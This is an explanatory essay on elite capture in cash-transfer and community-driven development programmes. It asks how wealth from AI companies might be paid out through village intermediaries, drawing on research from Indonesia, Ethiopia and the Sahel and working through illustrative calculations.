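# Elite capture when AI-derived wealth is distributed through local intermediaries

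## What elite capture is and where local intermediaries stand in a payment

Elite capture, a term from development economics, means that people with local power obtain more of a public benefit than the programme's rules would give them. These elites get their power from office, wealth or standing, and the term usually covers their relatives too. A village head who puts his prosperous brother on a list of poor households has captured a benefit, and so has a committee chairwoman who steers a grant for a well to her own end of the village.

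Suppose a fund has $30,000 for a poor village of 1,000 people, or about 200 households, and wants to give $500 to each of the 60 poorest households. Nobody at the fund has ever been there, but the village head knows every family. The fund could ask him to choose the recipients, and could also send him the cash to hand out. Or it could bypass him by choosing households with a statistical formula and paying them by mobile phone. He can help because he knows, for example, who lost a harvest last month, but involving him also gives him a chance to take some of the benefit for himself. In either role he would be a local intermediary, which is a person or body close to the recipients that selects them, handles their money or decides how to spend it. Chiefs, committees, local officials, traders and payment agents can all be local intermediaries.

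Wealth from AI companies may soon raise the same question on a large scale. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the AI company Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make direct payments to specific populations. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend from AI that could begin with the poorest communities. The evidence about intermediaries comes from older programmes, mainly government transfers and development grants, so applying it to AI money is an inference.

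### The three jobs

Between a fund and a household, somebody may have to select the recipients, handle the money and, where part of it pays for something the village shares, decide what to buy. One person often does all of these jobs, but a fund can give each job to a different body or do it itself.

Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives, Administrative Capture and Preference Aggregation in Community-Based Targeting*, set up a small cash programme in Ethiopia. In each community they brought together six leaders: a village official, an elder, a religious figure, a women's representative, a youth representative, and a teacher or extension worker. Where the budget was real, it was 10,000 or 20,000 birr (about $180 or $360). The leaders decided how much of it to keep for "administrative costs", ranked 20 households by need, chose which of them would get money, and set the amount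 for each. The next day, the leaders and the researchers' staff together paid the chosen households at the village centre, and every recipient signed for the exact sum. Ranking and choosing households is selection, while keeping back a share and paying out the rest is handling. The signature protects only the last step, because households the leaders didn't choose sign nothing.

### Selecting the recipients

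Targeting means choosing who receives a benefit when not everyone does. Paying $500 to the 60 poorest of 200 households, instead of $150 to all of them, is targeting. An inclusion error is a payment to someone who should not qualify, such as a trader with a brick house and a van. An exclusion error is a failure to pay someone who should qualify, such as a day labourer who was away when the committee wrote its list. When the number of places is fixed, each inclusion error also causes an exclusion error, because the trader takes a place that would have gone to a poor household.

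In poor countries most people farm or work informally, so the state cannot see what they earn and cannot target payments using income records, as rich countries do. Many governments instead use a proxy means test (PMT), a formula that predicts a household's consumption from easily observed characteristics. Follett and Henderson (2022) describe its two stages in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*. Statisticians first use a household survey of income or spending to estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with it, which gives each characteristic a weight. Officials then collect the same characteristics from all households in the programme area, add up the weighted values and pay the households with the lowest totals. A family of seven with an earth floor and no motorbike might qualify without anyone asking what it spends.

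The main alternative is community-based targeting (CBT), in which community members or their leaders choose the recipients, often in a meeting that ranks households by need. Indonesia used a version of it in 2020 to send cash to people its other programmes had missed during the pandemic. As Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues describe in *Community Targeting at Scale*, each village head appointed a committee of at least three people, which consulted neighbourhood heads and drew up a list of recipients. A public meeting with the elected village council then reviewed and certified the list. More than 8 million households received money this way.

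At this stage, capture means that local leaders put relatives and supporters on the list, sell places on it, or leave rivals off. They have less room to do this when a formula selects recipients than when they write the list themselves, but they still have some. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that for two of Indonesia's cash programmes, staff of the statistics bureau met local leaders to list potentially poor households, then ran the proxy means test on those households. A family that nobody put forward could go without a score, however poor it was.

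### Handling the money

Money can go missing even when the list of recipients is perfect. Leakage is the share of money or goods sent that does not reach the intended recipients. If the village head keeps $50 of each household's $500 and pays out the rest to all 60 households, the fund has sent $30,000, the households have received $27,000, and leakage is 10%. If all 60 households are poor, a check of the list would find nothing wrong. Other forms of skimming include unofficial fees charged by payment agents and sacks of subsidised rice that are a few kilograms short.

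Local implementers may also keep more money for "administrative costs" than the work cost them, which is called administrative capture. If a committee spends $100 on transport and phone calls but records $1,000, it has captured $900, and its accounts will still balance.

### Deciding on shared spending

The fund might decide that the village needs a road or a water supply more than it needs 60 separate payments. Grants for such projects usually take the form of community-driven development (CDD), which the World Bank, in *Community-Driven Development* (2013), defines as an approach that gives community groups control of "development decisions and resources". A village receives a grant and decides what to build or buy, usually through an elected committee and with help from outside facilitators. A national project of this kind in Benin gave the residents of Woukpokpoe village access to clean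 water. Wong and Guggenheim, in *Community-driven development*, counted more than 190 active CDD projects in 78 countries with World Bank support alone.

Shared spending is open to ordinary theft, and careful design does not always prevent it. *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau, 2004) describes a European aid organisation that worked with a village association in a Sahelian country, led by a young schoolteacher who was the son of a local chief. The organisation spent two years strengthening the association before sending any investment money, and a special committee wrote rules for the budget. The leader still falsified accounts and inflated invoices, while contractors used poor materials.

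Capture can also happen when all the money is accounted for. The World Bank's *CDD and Elite Capture* (2008) includes cases in which elites steer a decision towards their own priorities at the community's expense. For example, a village head might persuade a committee to run a new road past his fields when most families wanted it to reach the clinic. If all the money went into the road, leakage would be zero, but the head would still have obtained more than his share, because the rules gave the decision to the village.

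Influence that does no evident harm is harder to classify. The World Bank cites Jamaica's Social Investment Fund, where well-connected people dominated much of the decision-making but residents were highly satisfied with the results, and allows that such capture may be "benevolent". Some of this influence may not be capture at all, since a teacher who reads the tender documents and argues well at a meeting has taken nothing. But satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The members of Platteau's village association were satisfied too. They stood by their leader because they believed the people close to him had all gained something, and they thought it natural that a leader should gain most.

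### Power that outlasts the payment

Entrenchment is the lasting power an elite can gain by controlling a flow of benefits, whether or not anyone steals. An audit of the money would not detect it. Even if the village head writes an honest list every year, sixty households owe their $500 to him, the other 140 hope to be on the next list, and few people in either group will want to run against him in an election.

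Platteau quotes a warning from Esman and Uphoff (1984) about agencies that work through local leaders to save time. The more training and resources the leaders receive, the more distant they become from the other members, and the agency may end up "entrenching a privileged minority". Platteau's own case fits this warning. An aid organisation asked for sanctions against a schoolteacher over fraud in the village association he had founded. The association's general assembly re-elected him, and the accountant who had helped to uncover the fraud lost his job. The villagers needed the association to qualify for aid, and most of them believed they would have had nothing without the teacher.

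### Errors and payments that are not capture

A list can contain the wrong names without any elite capture. The data behind a formula go out of date (Indonesia's last full targeting census before the pandemic was in 2015), and even with current data a formula predicts consumption only roughly. Neighbours can also be mistaken about each other.

People also disagree in good faith about who is poor. Suppose a widow lives on $2.20 a day, her married neighbour lives on $2.00, and one place is left on the list. Judged by consumption alone, the neighbour is poorer. A village meeting may well choose the widow, because she has no one to fall back on if she becomes ill. An evaluator who judges by consumption will then record one inclusion error and one exclusion error, while the villagers will see none. In Indonesia, Sumarto and colleagues found that communities were more likely to choose widows than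 other households with the same consumption.

To tell such a preference from favouritism, the researchers had asked households to rank their neighbours from worst off to best off before any selection took place. A list based on the local idea of poverty should match these rankings better than one that leaders have filled with friends. The test depends on people answering frankly, and Platteau doubts that they always do when ranking someone who has power over them.

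Alatas and colleagues looked at elites directly. They asked residents to name the local leaders and the leaders' relatives, and kept formal elites, who hold office, apart from informal ones such as teachers and religious leaders. They then estimated, in simplified form:

chance of receiving the benefit = a + b × (1 if elite, 0 if not) + c × log(consumption per person)

The equation controls for consumption, so b compares elite households with others that are equally poor. If b is 0.05, a relative of the village head is five percentage points more likely to get the benefit than a neighbour who consumes the same amount. This is a sensible measure of capture in selection, but a positive b could partly reflect hardships that consumption misses. Also, b doesn't measure cash that disappears after the list is final.

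Researchers also cannot tell from b alone whether a different way of choosing recipients would have produced less capture. Villages that choose to hold open meetings may have had more honest leaders to begin with. A randomized evaluation deals with this by assigning people or places to different arrangements by lottery, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the arrangement. In a sample of 400 Indonesian villages, Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned half to select recipients through the government's usual proxy means test and half to select them through community meetings. They also randomly varied who could attend the meetings. In some villages the neighbourhood head invited only five to eight local leaders, and in the rest everyone could come.

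Capture can also be confused with wages, because an intermediary's work takes time. Follett and Henderson cite ranking exercises in Burkina Faso that took each community half a day on average, and Abay and colleagues note that Ethiopian leaders often do such work without pay. A village head who keeps $20 for two days of walking between houses may only be collecting a fair fee that no one offered him. Platteau's schoolteacher made a similar argument, saying the money was his due for organising the association, but his case is much easier to judge because the aid organisation was already paying him a comfortable salary for that work.

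Abay and colleagues built this distinction into their experiment. They paid each of the six leaders 300 birr, about $5, for their time, separately from the transfer budget, and let the group keep up to 10% of that budget. For a budget of 20,000 birr, the maximum was about 333 birr per leader, slightly more than the fee. The work required little beyond the leaders' time and the effort of reaching households, so the researchers treat what the leaders kept as administrative capture. One could object that the rules permitted it and that the leaders may not have considered 300 birr a fair fee. A fund can avoid most of this dispute by fixing the fee in advance, announcing it in the village and allowing nothing more.

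## Theory: what local leaders know and what they can take

*Decentralized Targeting of an Antipoverty Program* (Galasso and Ravallion, 2005) describes the community organisations that choose recipients as "better informed" but "potentially less accountable". Much of the theory of elite capture concerns when the extra information justifies the loss of control.

*Political Decentralization* (Mookherjee 2014) reviews an argument economists made in the 1990s that local control can make public services more accountable. Suppose a nurse at a village clinic rarely comes to work. Her patients know this but may not have proof that would satisfy a ministry in the capital, so the ministry can't discipline her. If an elected local council runs the clinic, the patients can vote the council out without proof. They can also compare their council's record with that of the next district. A foreign fund is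 even further from the patients than a ministry, so it has more to gain from their judgment. But the argument depends on fair elections, which many chiefs and village committees never face.

### What neighbours know and whether they use it

Conning and Kevane (2002), in *Community-Based Targeting Mechanisms for Social Safety Nets*, reviewed programmes in which communities chose recipients. They argue that local people often know more than outside officials about a household's needs and recent troubles, but the studies they cite differ on how much more. In Honduras, researchers asked randomly selected groups of residents to rank households by wealth and vulnerability, and the groups' rankings matched only weakly. In Bangladesh, group ratings agreed well with indicators from a much more expensive household survey.

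An intermediary also needs a reason to use what he knows. In the early 1990s Albania paid poor households through local offices of a ministry, whose staff had little incentive to check who was eligible. The government then gave each commune a fixed grant to distribute. This gave communes a reason to check, because money that went to a comfortable family was no longer available for a poor one. Conning and Kevane report that the communes' targeting compared well with that of safety nets in other low-income countries.

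An intermediary who deals with the same villagers in many matters may have another reason to be honest, since they can retaliate elsewhere if he cheats them. Platteau argues that the same ties discourage villagers from reporting their patron, because they will depend on him for years after the aid agency leaves and have more to lose than to gain. Both arguments are plausible, and which effect is stronger probably depends on who needs whom. A shopkeeper on a committee can lose customers if he cheats, but a landowner whose tenants owe him money has little to fear from them.

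Communities may also prefer not to help their poorest members, in which case even an honest vote could exclude them. In one Slovakian village, the council represented the majority population and denied Roma residents access to village land for housing. In south-eastern Mexico, refugees asked to join a farming community and agreed to pay an entrance fee. After two years they accepted that a faction would veto them, and they received none of the community's benefits although they needed them most.

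Conning and Kevane distinguish delegation from devolution. Under delegation, the fund sets the goal, such as paying the poorest households, and asks the village to help meet it. Under devolution, the village also chooses the goal, so the fund has no clear standard for judging whether the program failed. They favour a mixture in which outsiders set the rules and audit the results while local people keep some discretion. Where a dominant group is likely to shut others out, they suggest reserving places by category, as the Indian state of Karnataka did when it set aside a quarter of local council seats for women.

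### When capture is worse locally than nationally

The *Federalist Papers* suggest that powerful interests dominate small governments more easily than large ones. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) examines this claim using a model in which two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich residents. Informed voters consider how each party's policy would affect them, while campaign spending sways uninformed voters. Some of the rich fund the campaigns, and in return the parties shift their policies towards what the rich want.

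Each party then behaves as if it were adding up residents' welfare with unequal weights:

weight on a poor resident = informed share of the poor

weight on a rich resident = informed share of the rich + (l × h × u × G)

Here l is the share of the rich who contribute, h is the power of campaign money to sway uninformed voters, u is the share of voters who are uninformed, and G is the party's chance of winning. If everyone is informed, u is zero and all residents count equally.

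Suppose a district is 60% poor, 30% middle-income and 10% rich, and that 30% of the poor, 60% of the middle group and 90% of the rich are informed. Then 55% of all voters are uninformed. Suppose also that half of the rich contribute, h is 1 and the race is even. A rich resident's weight is then 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.55 × 0.5, or about 1.04, and a poor resident's is 0.3, so the party gives the rich resident about 3.5 times as much weight. If the informed share of the poor rises to 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.7. If that share stays at 30% but the party is certain to win, the ratio rises to 3.9, because its backers know their money will not be wasted.

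In this model, poverty, illiteracy, inequality and weak competition all make capture worse. These conditions can exist at either level of government, so they don't by themselves make local capture worse than national capture. Bardhan and Mookherjee show that capture is equal at both levels when all districts are alike and swing together, the majority wins the national election, and voters are as well informed and the rich as well organised locally as nationally. Capture is worse locally if voters know less about local politics, perhaps because the media ignore it, or if the rich organise more easily in a small place.

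Other differences reverse the result. If otherwise similar districts have unpredictable local swings, the favourite is less likely to win a local race than a national one, so the rich have less reason to pay for its campaign and local capture is lower. But if every district is loyal to one party and the loyalties cancel out nationally, the winners of local races are predictable and local capture is higher.

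Inequality also matters because a national party can spend its campaign money where it sways the most votes, which tends to be in unequal districts with many uninformed voters. When extra spending brings diminishing returns, national capture falls between the levels in the most equal and the most unequal districts. Moving a programme from national to local government then reduces capture in equal districts and increases it in unequal ones. Consistent with the prediction about inequality, Conning and Kevane report that when village school committees in Bangladesh chose recipients for a food programme, the poor received less in villages with more unequal incomes.

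The model describes elected governments, but a hereditary chief doesn't need campaign money. The closest case in the model is a party that is certain to win, which is the most vulnerable to capture. A chief may still worry about rivals or families moving away, which the equation doesn't include. A fund could use the model to identify warning signs, such as concentrated land ownership, low literacy and a leader whom nobody can remove, but not to estimate how much money would go missing.

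### Why the source of the money matters

A local government that pays for a service with its own taxes can do more harm than one that distributes a gift, because it can charge the poor for something that mainly benefits the rich. *Corruption and Decentralization of Infrastructure Delivery in Developing Countries* (Bardhan and Mookherjee 2001) compares local control with a central bureaucracy for services such as electricity and irrigation. In its model, central bureaucrats sell the service for bribes, as a monopolist would. They supply too little of it, and small users pay so much in bribes that they gain nothing. The local government responds to its residents but gives elites extra weight.

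When local taxes fund the service, local control is worse than the corrupt bureaucracy if capture is severe enough, because the local government can tax everyone to supply the elite. When user fees fund it, local control is better however severe the capture, because residents can refuse to buy and so can't be forced to subsidise the rich. When grants from the centre fund it, either system could be better. Local governments exaggerate their needs to get larger grants, and the centre responds by holding back money. This restricts the service for everyone, but it also limits how much of it elites can take.

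Cash for the poor is closest to the case of central grants. User fees are no help, because people who qualify for an anti-poverty programme can't afford them. *Decentralizing antipoverty program delivery in developing countries* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2005) presents a separate model of such programmes, in which local delivery reduces costs and can improve targeting within a region. But high-poverty regions may lose out, because their local governments are more captured and the centre sends them smaller grants. A fund that moved its money to the villages with the most honest leaders would risk the same outcome, since some of the poorest people live under the worst leaders.

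### Leaders who misreport what the village needs

When a fund asks a village for a proposal, it usually comes from the elite. Platteau, Somville and Wahhaj (2013), in *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion*, model an elite that proposes a project to a donor who knows only roughly what the poor need. They find that giving the donor better information may increase capture, although one would expect it to make proposals more honest. An increase is likely when the donor's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

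To see one way this could happen, suppose a village needs a road to its clinic, but the head wants it to end near his fields. The fund will reject any road that ends more than a kilometre from the clinic. If the fund knows exactly where the clinic is, the head can propose a road that stops 990 metres away and be sure of approval. If the fund has only a rough idea, that proposal might fail, so he has a reason to move the road closer. The example depends on the fund tolerating a gap of a kilometre. If the fund had a better alternative use for its money, it could be stricter, and in the same model this generally reduces capture. However, in an earlier version of the paper, Platteau and colleagues found that more tolerant donors may serve the poor better under certain conditions.

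### Paying in instalments

Platteau's 2004 article begins with a single payment. The leader proposes a split, and the villagers can only accept it or refuse. If they refuse, the donor sees that the leader lacks their support and sends nothing, so they accept even a small share. Game theorists call this an ultimatum game.

The donor can improve the villagers' position by paying in instalments, with the smaller one first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor sends a village $30,000 in two payments. The leader can keep a fifth of each payment without much risk, but if he keeps all of the first, the donor will notice and cancel the second. If the payments are $15,000 each, he steals the first, because that brings him $15,000 and keeping a fifth of both brings him only $6,000. If the donor sends $5,000 first and $25,000 later, stealing the first payment brings him only $5,000, so he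 does better by keeping a fifth of both.

No payment follows the last one, so a selfish leader would take all $25,000, and a fund that expected this would not send it. The same reasoning applies to any known number of payments. Platteau's solution relies on a norm that a leader may not reduce the villagers' share once he has set it. A leader who passed on four-fifths of the first payment must then pass on at least four-fifths of the second.

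This works only if the villagers can hold the leader to the split but are too weak to negotiate it themselves. If they could negotiate it, they would not need the instalments. Platteau infers from the schoolteacher's re-election that the members of the Sahelian association were in this position. The re-election is weak evidence, since members who were afraid to complain might also have re-elected him.

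Paying in instalments also requires patience. In the example, the first payment must stay below $6,000, so the poor wait for most of their money. Platteau reports that in a model he built with Frédéric Gaspart, an impatient agency pays more at the start and spends more on monitoring to compensate, but the poor still end up with a smaller share. Competition between donors has a similar effect. If a second agency would give the dishonest leader another $5,000 to start again, stealing is worth $10,000 to him, and the fund's threat no longer deters him.

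Aid agencies could share a blacklist of dishonest leaders, but each has reasons not to contribute to it. Reporting a fraud costs money and mainly helps other agencies, and the public may stop giving to an agency that admits it lost funds. Platteau advises those who finance aid agencies to treat a reported fraud as a sign that the agency's monitoring works.

A payment with no planned end would avoid the problem of the last instalment, because the leader would always have a future payment to lose. A permanent dividend from AI wealth might have this advantage if the fund were willing to stop paying a village whose leader stole, but stopping payment would also punish the families he stole from.

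### A break-even rule

A simple calculation can show when a local route delivers more money to the poor than a direct one. For each dollar sent, the poor receive:

(1 − c) × (1 − d) × a

Here c is the share spent on administration, d is the share of the remainder that someone diverts, and a is the share of delivered money that goes to poor households. A payment to the village head's well-off brother lowers a, while an illegal fee that the head charges a poor widow raises d. Excess "administrative costs" count toward c.

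The numbers in the table are invented. The direct route uses a formula and mobile payments, while the local route relies on a village committee, which costs less to run. Diversion is zero in every row.

| Case and route | c | a | Poor receive per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, direct | 0.10 | 0.55 | $0.495 |
| Case 1, local | 0.03 | 0.60 | $0.582 |
| Case 2, direct | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.540 |
| Case 2, local | 0.03 | 0.55 | $0.534 |

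In the first case the committee is cheaper than the direct route and better at finding the poor, so it can lose some money and still do better. The two routes are equal when 0.582 × (1 − d) = 0.495, where d is the share that goes missing, which makes d about 15%. Out of $30,000, the poor would receive $14,850 by the direct route. By the local route they would receive $16,587 if 5% went missing, but about $13,100 if 25% did.

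In the second case, the formula identifies the poor more accurately than the committee does, and the committee's lower costs don't quite make up for the difference. The local route is therefore worse even if everyone is honest. Accuracy matters as much as honesty, and a fund that measured only theft would make the wrong choice here.

A fund can also have the committee choose the households and then pay them directly. Using the first case's numbers, with administration still at 10%, the poor receive 0.90 × 0.60, or $0.54 per dollar. This is more than they receive under the fully direct route, and more than under the fully local one whenever the committee would divert more than about 7%.

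The rule counts only money. It omits entrenchment, so a route that makes the head more powerful can score as well as one that doesn't. It also omits legitimacy, which often favours the local route. Villagers may more readily accept a slightly worse list they made themselves than a better one from a formula nobody can explain. Conning and Kevane add that communities may waste resources competing for control of a programme, for instance by holding rallies to create the appearance of participation.

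Insurance among neighbours is harder to account for. Families in poor villages often help one another through an illness or a failed harvest. If a neighbour stops helping a widow because she now gets $500, she gains less than $500. If she shares the money with a neighbour who missed out, it matters less who is on the list than the rule implies. The rule also gives every poor household equal weight, although a dollar does more for the poorest. The Indonesian experiments have measured the welfare lost to capture as well as the money.

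### Larger sums

The rule treats d as fixed, but diversion may grow with the size of the budget. A village head who gets caught may lose his position and his neighbours' trust, and that loss may be about as large for a $3,000 budget as for a $300,000 one, even though he could steal a hundred times more from the larger budget. Suppose that in the first case above, leaders divert 5% of a small budget and 20% of a large one. The local route would then give the poor $0.55 per dollar of the small budget but only $0.47 per dollar of the large one, less than the direct route's $0.495.

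Theorists have raised related doubts about large programmes. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's 2005 model, local delivery improves targeting within regions "at low program scales". In *Is Cheap Aid Money for Participatory Development Desirable for the Poor?*, Gaspart and Platteau argue that poverty may not fall roughly in line with the amount of aid, because of local elite capture.

But a larger budget could also make leaders more honest. More villagers would come to the meeting, and a fund could more easily justify the cost of an audit. Researchers can test which effect is stronger by randomly assigning budgets of different sizes to similar groups of leaders, then comparing the shares they divert and the accuracy of their lists. The comparison has to use shares because the same $100 theft takes a smaller proportion of a larger budget. The $30,000 in the village example is more than 80 times the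 larger budget in the Ethiopian experiment by Abay and colleagues.

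## Experiments on who selects the recipients

Researchers in Indonesia compared community selection with a formula in 2008 and 2009, when each chosen household received a single payment of about $3, and again in 2010 and 2011, when the benefit was worth almost $1,000. If leaders cheat more when there is more to gain, the lists should have been worse in the second experiment. Both experiments tested only selection, not whether villagers would hand over cash honestly. In 2020 the government used community selection to choose more than 8 million households.

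### Ranking neighbours for a $3 payment

Indonesia launched a national cash programme in 2005. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor and that the programme missed 47% of the poor. Villagers protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the national statistics bureau to test other ways of choosing recipients. They took one neighbourhood, with an average of 54 households, in each of 640 villages and fixed in advance how many households would receive 30,000 rupiah, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

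A lottery assigned a third of the villages to a proxy means test (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010 draft). Enumerators went door to door recording 49 characteristics of each household. Each district had its own formula for predicting consumption from these characteristics, and on average the formulas explained about 48% of the variation.

Another third of the villages held meetings. A facilitator went from house to house encouraging people to come, and on average 45% of households did. The residents discussed each household and ranked them from poorest to best off by hanging cards with their names on a string. The poorest households received the money. In the remaining villages, residents at the meeting picked one and a half times as many households as could receive the money, and the formula then chose among them.

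Beforehand, a survey firm had measured what a sample of households consumed. The researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By this measure, the meetings made about 10% more errors than the formula, a difference of three percentage points. Having the formula choose from the meeting's shortlist didn't eliminate this difference. But the meetings were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest, those living on less than $1 a day. In simulations of a typical Indonesian programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate.

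Villagers preferred the meetings. They made 60% fewer complaints than people in the formula villages, and staff had fewer difficulties handing out the money. The meetings cost $65 per village, compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the combination. Including the value of villagers' time, the meetings cost $110 and the formula $153.

Long meetings seem to tire people. The researchers randomized the order in which each meeting discussed households, to compare the first decisions with the last. Villagers chose better than the formula did early in a meeting, but their accuracy fell as it went on. A village of 200 households might therefore do better to hold several neighbourhood meetings than one large one, although the experiment didn't test this.

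The evidence mostly suggests that the meetings' extra errors arose because villagers cared about more than consumption, rather than because they didn't know what their neighbours consumed. Villagers' rankings predicted consumption even after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula, so neighbours knew things that the enumerators hadn't recorded. They also gave a household's ability to earn a living more weight than consumption alone would justify.

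### Larger benefits and a national programme

The Indonesian government wanted to know whether these results would hold when more money was at stake. It was expanding a programme that paid poor families if they kept up school attendance and health checks, and it randomized the selection method, according to Sumarto and colleagues. Recipients would get quarterly payments worth almost $1,000 over six years. The programme was meant for only about the poorest 6% of people, and a household had to include a child or a pregnant woman to qualify.

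Villagers had less freedom at these meetings than in the pilot. They first saw a list of poor households that the formula had chosen, which filled about three-quarters of the places. They could then remove names, suggest others and rank them all. In a further 100 villages, they could add names but not remove any. A village head who wanted to add his brother would have had to do so at a meeting where villagers had already seen an official list of poorer people.

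The 2020 programme had fewer safeguards. Village governments ran the selection without outside facilitators and paid for the transfers from a block grant they would otherwise have spent mostly on public works. About 37 million households were eligible, and each chosen household could receive up to about $186 over six months.

Sumarto and colleagues measured how strongly each list favoured the poor by estimating how a household's odds of being chosen changed with its consumption. Odds are the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen. If the estimated coefficient on the logarithm of consumption is b, then:

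change in odds when consumption doubles = 2^b − 1

In the pilot, b was −1.287, so doubling a household's consumption cut its odds of being chosen by 59%. For example, a household with a 30% chance would have had a 15% chance if it had consumed twice as much.

| | Pilot, 2008–09 | Trial, 2010–11 | National programme, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per household | $3 once | About $970 over six years | Up to $186 over six months |
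| Fall in odds when consumption doubles | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| How much richer recipients were than a simulated formula's | 6% | 10% | 13% |

The lists favoured the poor more strongly in the high-stakes trial than in the pilot. The national figure is weaker, but people already receiving other aid couldn't apply, which removed many of the poorest households from the comparison. Across all of the government's anti-poverty programmes combined, a rural household with twice the consumption of another had 56% lower odds of getting any benefit, close to the pilot's figure.

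The last row of the table probably overstates how well the formula would work in practice, because the researchers simulated it with fresh, carefully collected data, while a real government would have used older and rougher records. Recipients chosen by the meetings in the two experiments were only 3% to 4% richer than those chosen by the formula that officials had actually applied, and the difference could have been due to chance.

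Households in the larger trial were also more satisfied with the meetings, rating them on average about 0.24 points higher than the 2.66 that households gave the formula. Village heads preferred the meetings too. But unlike in the pilot, people in the meeting villages wanted to correct the list about as often as people in the formula villages. Nobody measured satisfaction with the method in the national programme.

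Sumarto and colleagues also looked at whether villages chose recipients less well when they had more to give. Nearly 70% of the block-grant money was split equally among villages, so small villages could pay a larger share of their households than large ones. Small and large villages favoured the poor to a similar degree.

These results are encouraging about larger sums but not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly assign the size of the benefit, and the two experiments took place in mostly different provinces under different rules. They report no test of whether leaders' relatives did better than other families in the national programme, where leaders had the most freedom.

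### Whether leaders favoured their relatives

Alatas and colleagues ran such a test for the 2010–11 trial, using the equation from the first section. They counted a household as elite if at least two of its neighbours named it as a leader or as a leader's relative. On average, 15% of households attended the leaders-only meetings and 59% attended the open ones.

Leaders' families gained no advantage in either kind of meeting. Households with formal elites, meaning office-holders and their relatives, were about four percentage points less likely to receive the benefit than other households with the same consumption. They were even less likely to receive it when the meetings were closed, but that difference could be due to chance. The 2008–09 pilot, which also randomized who could attend, found no sign of capture either.

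However, leaders who don't favour their own relatives may still choose poorly. Sumarto and colleagues report that in the high-stakes trial, doubling a household's consumption cut its odds of selection by 77% after open meetings but by only 60% after closed ones. In the pilot, closed meetings had been slightly better than open ones at selecting poorer households. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, and the researchers consider the two kinds of meeting similar. But the change is in the direction we would expect if leaders choose worse when more money is at stake, and only a bigger experiment could show whether it is real.

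Alatas and colleagues did find capture in older programmes that hadn't been part of any experiment. Formal elites were about 5 percentage points more likely than equally poor neighbours to receive cash, 8 points more likely to get free health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal elites, such as teachers and religious leaders, were 6 to 7 points less likely to receive each benefit. Pooling the two groups would have hidden both effects, because they partly cancel out.

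One possible reason for the difference is that the older programmes covered far more people. The rice went to about three-quarters of households, and the cash and the insurance to around 40%, but the conditional payments reached only about 12% of the households in the survey. A village secretary with a decent house can plausibly claim to have a middle income, but he would have a harder time claiming to be among the poorest tenth.

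Another reason is that favouritism came in at a later stage. In a 2013 version of the study, Alatas and colleagues compared the government's 2008 list of poor households with the households that received benefits. Formal elites had no advantage on the list, but they did when local officials distributed the benefits, which suggests that someone had changed the names at the last minute. An auditor who checked only the list would have missed this. A fund could make such changes harder by paying exactly the households on a published list, without going through the village head.

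The 2013 paper also found that formal elites had a larger advantage in villages that received a large share of benefits for their level of poverty. Their advantage was, if anything, greater where villagers elected their head than where the government appointed him. This doesn't fit well with the theory that elections keep local leaders honest. But villages with elected heads are mostly rural and differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that elections cause capture.

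### What the favouritism cost

Finding that leaders' relatives have an advantage doesn't tell a fund how much that advantage matters. Alatas and colleagues estimated its cost by first asking how much richer the recipients were because of it:

rise in recipients' average consumption ≈ elite share of households × (elites' extra chance ÷ average chance) × elites' extra consumption

They used the largest advantage they had found, the 8 points for health insurance, which about 42% of households received. Formal elites and their relatives made up 15% of households and consumed 9% more than others:

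0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

The average recipient was only about 0.3% richer with favouritism than without it, because the elites were few, their advantage was modest, and they were not much better off than the people they displaced.

The researchers then calculated the loss in welfare. They used a standard formula in which the value of a small extra payment to a household is inversely proportional to the cube of its consumption, so a dollar given to a household that consumes 9% more than another is worth about 77% as much. They simulated each programme with and without the elites' advantage, keeping the number of recipients the same, and expressed the results as a share of the gain from choosing the poorest households perfectly.

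The health insurance programme achieved 61.8% of the possible gain with favouritism and would have achieved 62.9% without it. Across the three older programmes and the trial, removing favouritism would have added about half a percentage point. Collecting the data for the formula more carefully and applying the formula to every household would have added 7 to 17 points, depending on the programme. Alatas and colleagues therefore estimate that better administration would produce more than 20 times the gains of eliminating capture.

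Most of that improvement came from correcting careless or outdated records on the households that officials had already interviewed. For the conditional payments in the formula villages, accurate data on those households would have achieved 37% of the possible gain. Also adding all the households that nobody had nominated would have raised this only to 42%.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that training local leaders may do more good than excluding them. That is reasonable advice for villages like the ones they studied, but it depends heavily on the 9%. The exact version of their formula divides the product by one plus the first two terms, which hardly matters for Indonesia but does when elites take more:

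rise = (s × r × g) / (1 + s × r)

Here s is the elite share of households, r is the proportional increase in their chance of being chosen, and g is the proportion by which they are richer than the other recipients. Suppose that in another country elites are also 15% of households, but they are three times as rich as other recipients (so g is 2) and twice as likely to be chosen (so r is 1). The average recipient is then (0.15 × 1 × 2) / 1.15, or about 26%, richer because of favouritism. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its first row uses the Indonesian numbers, and the others are invented.

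| Elites' consumption | Elites' chance of being chosen | Rise in recipients' average consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 9% higher | 19% higher | 0.25% |
| 9% higher | Twice as high | 1.2% |
| Three times as high | 19% higher | 5.6% |
| Three times as high | Twice as high | 26% |

Even blatant favouritism barely changes who benefits when elites are only slightly richer, but a modest bias does more damage when they are much richer. The welfare loss grows faster than it appears from the table, because the researchers assume that a dollar is worth less than 4% as much to a household that is three times as rich. A fund could therefore learn a lot from a small survey comparing the living standards of leaders' families with those of the poor before it decides how much to worry about the leaders' lists.

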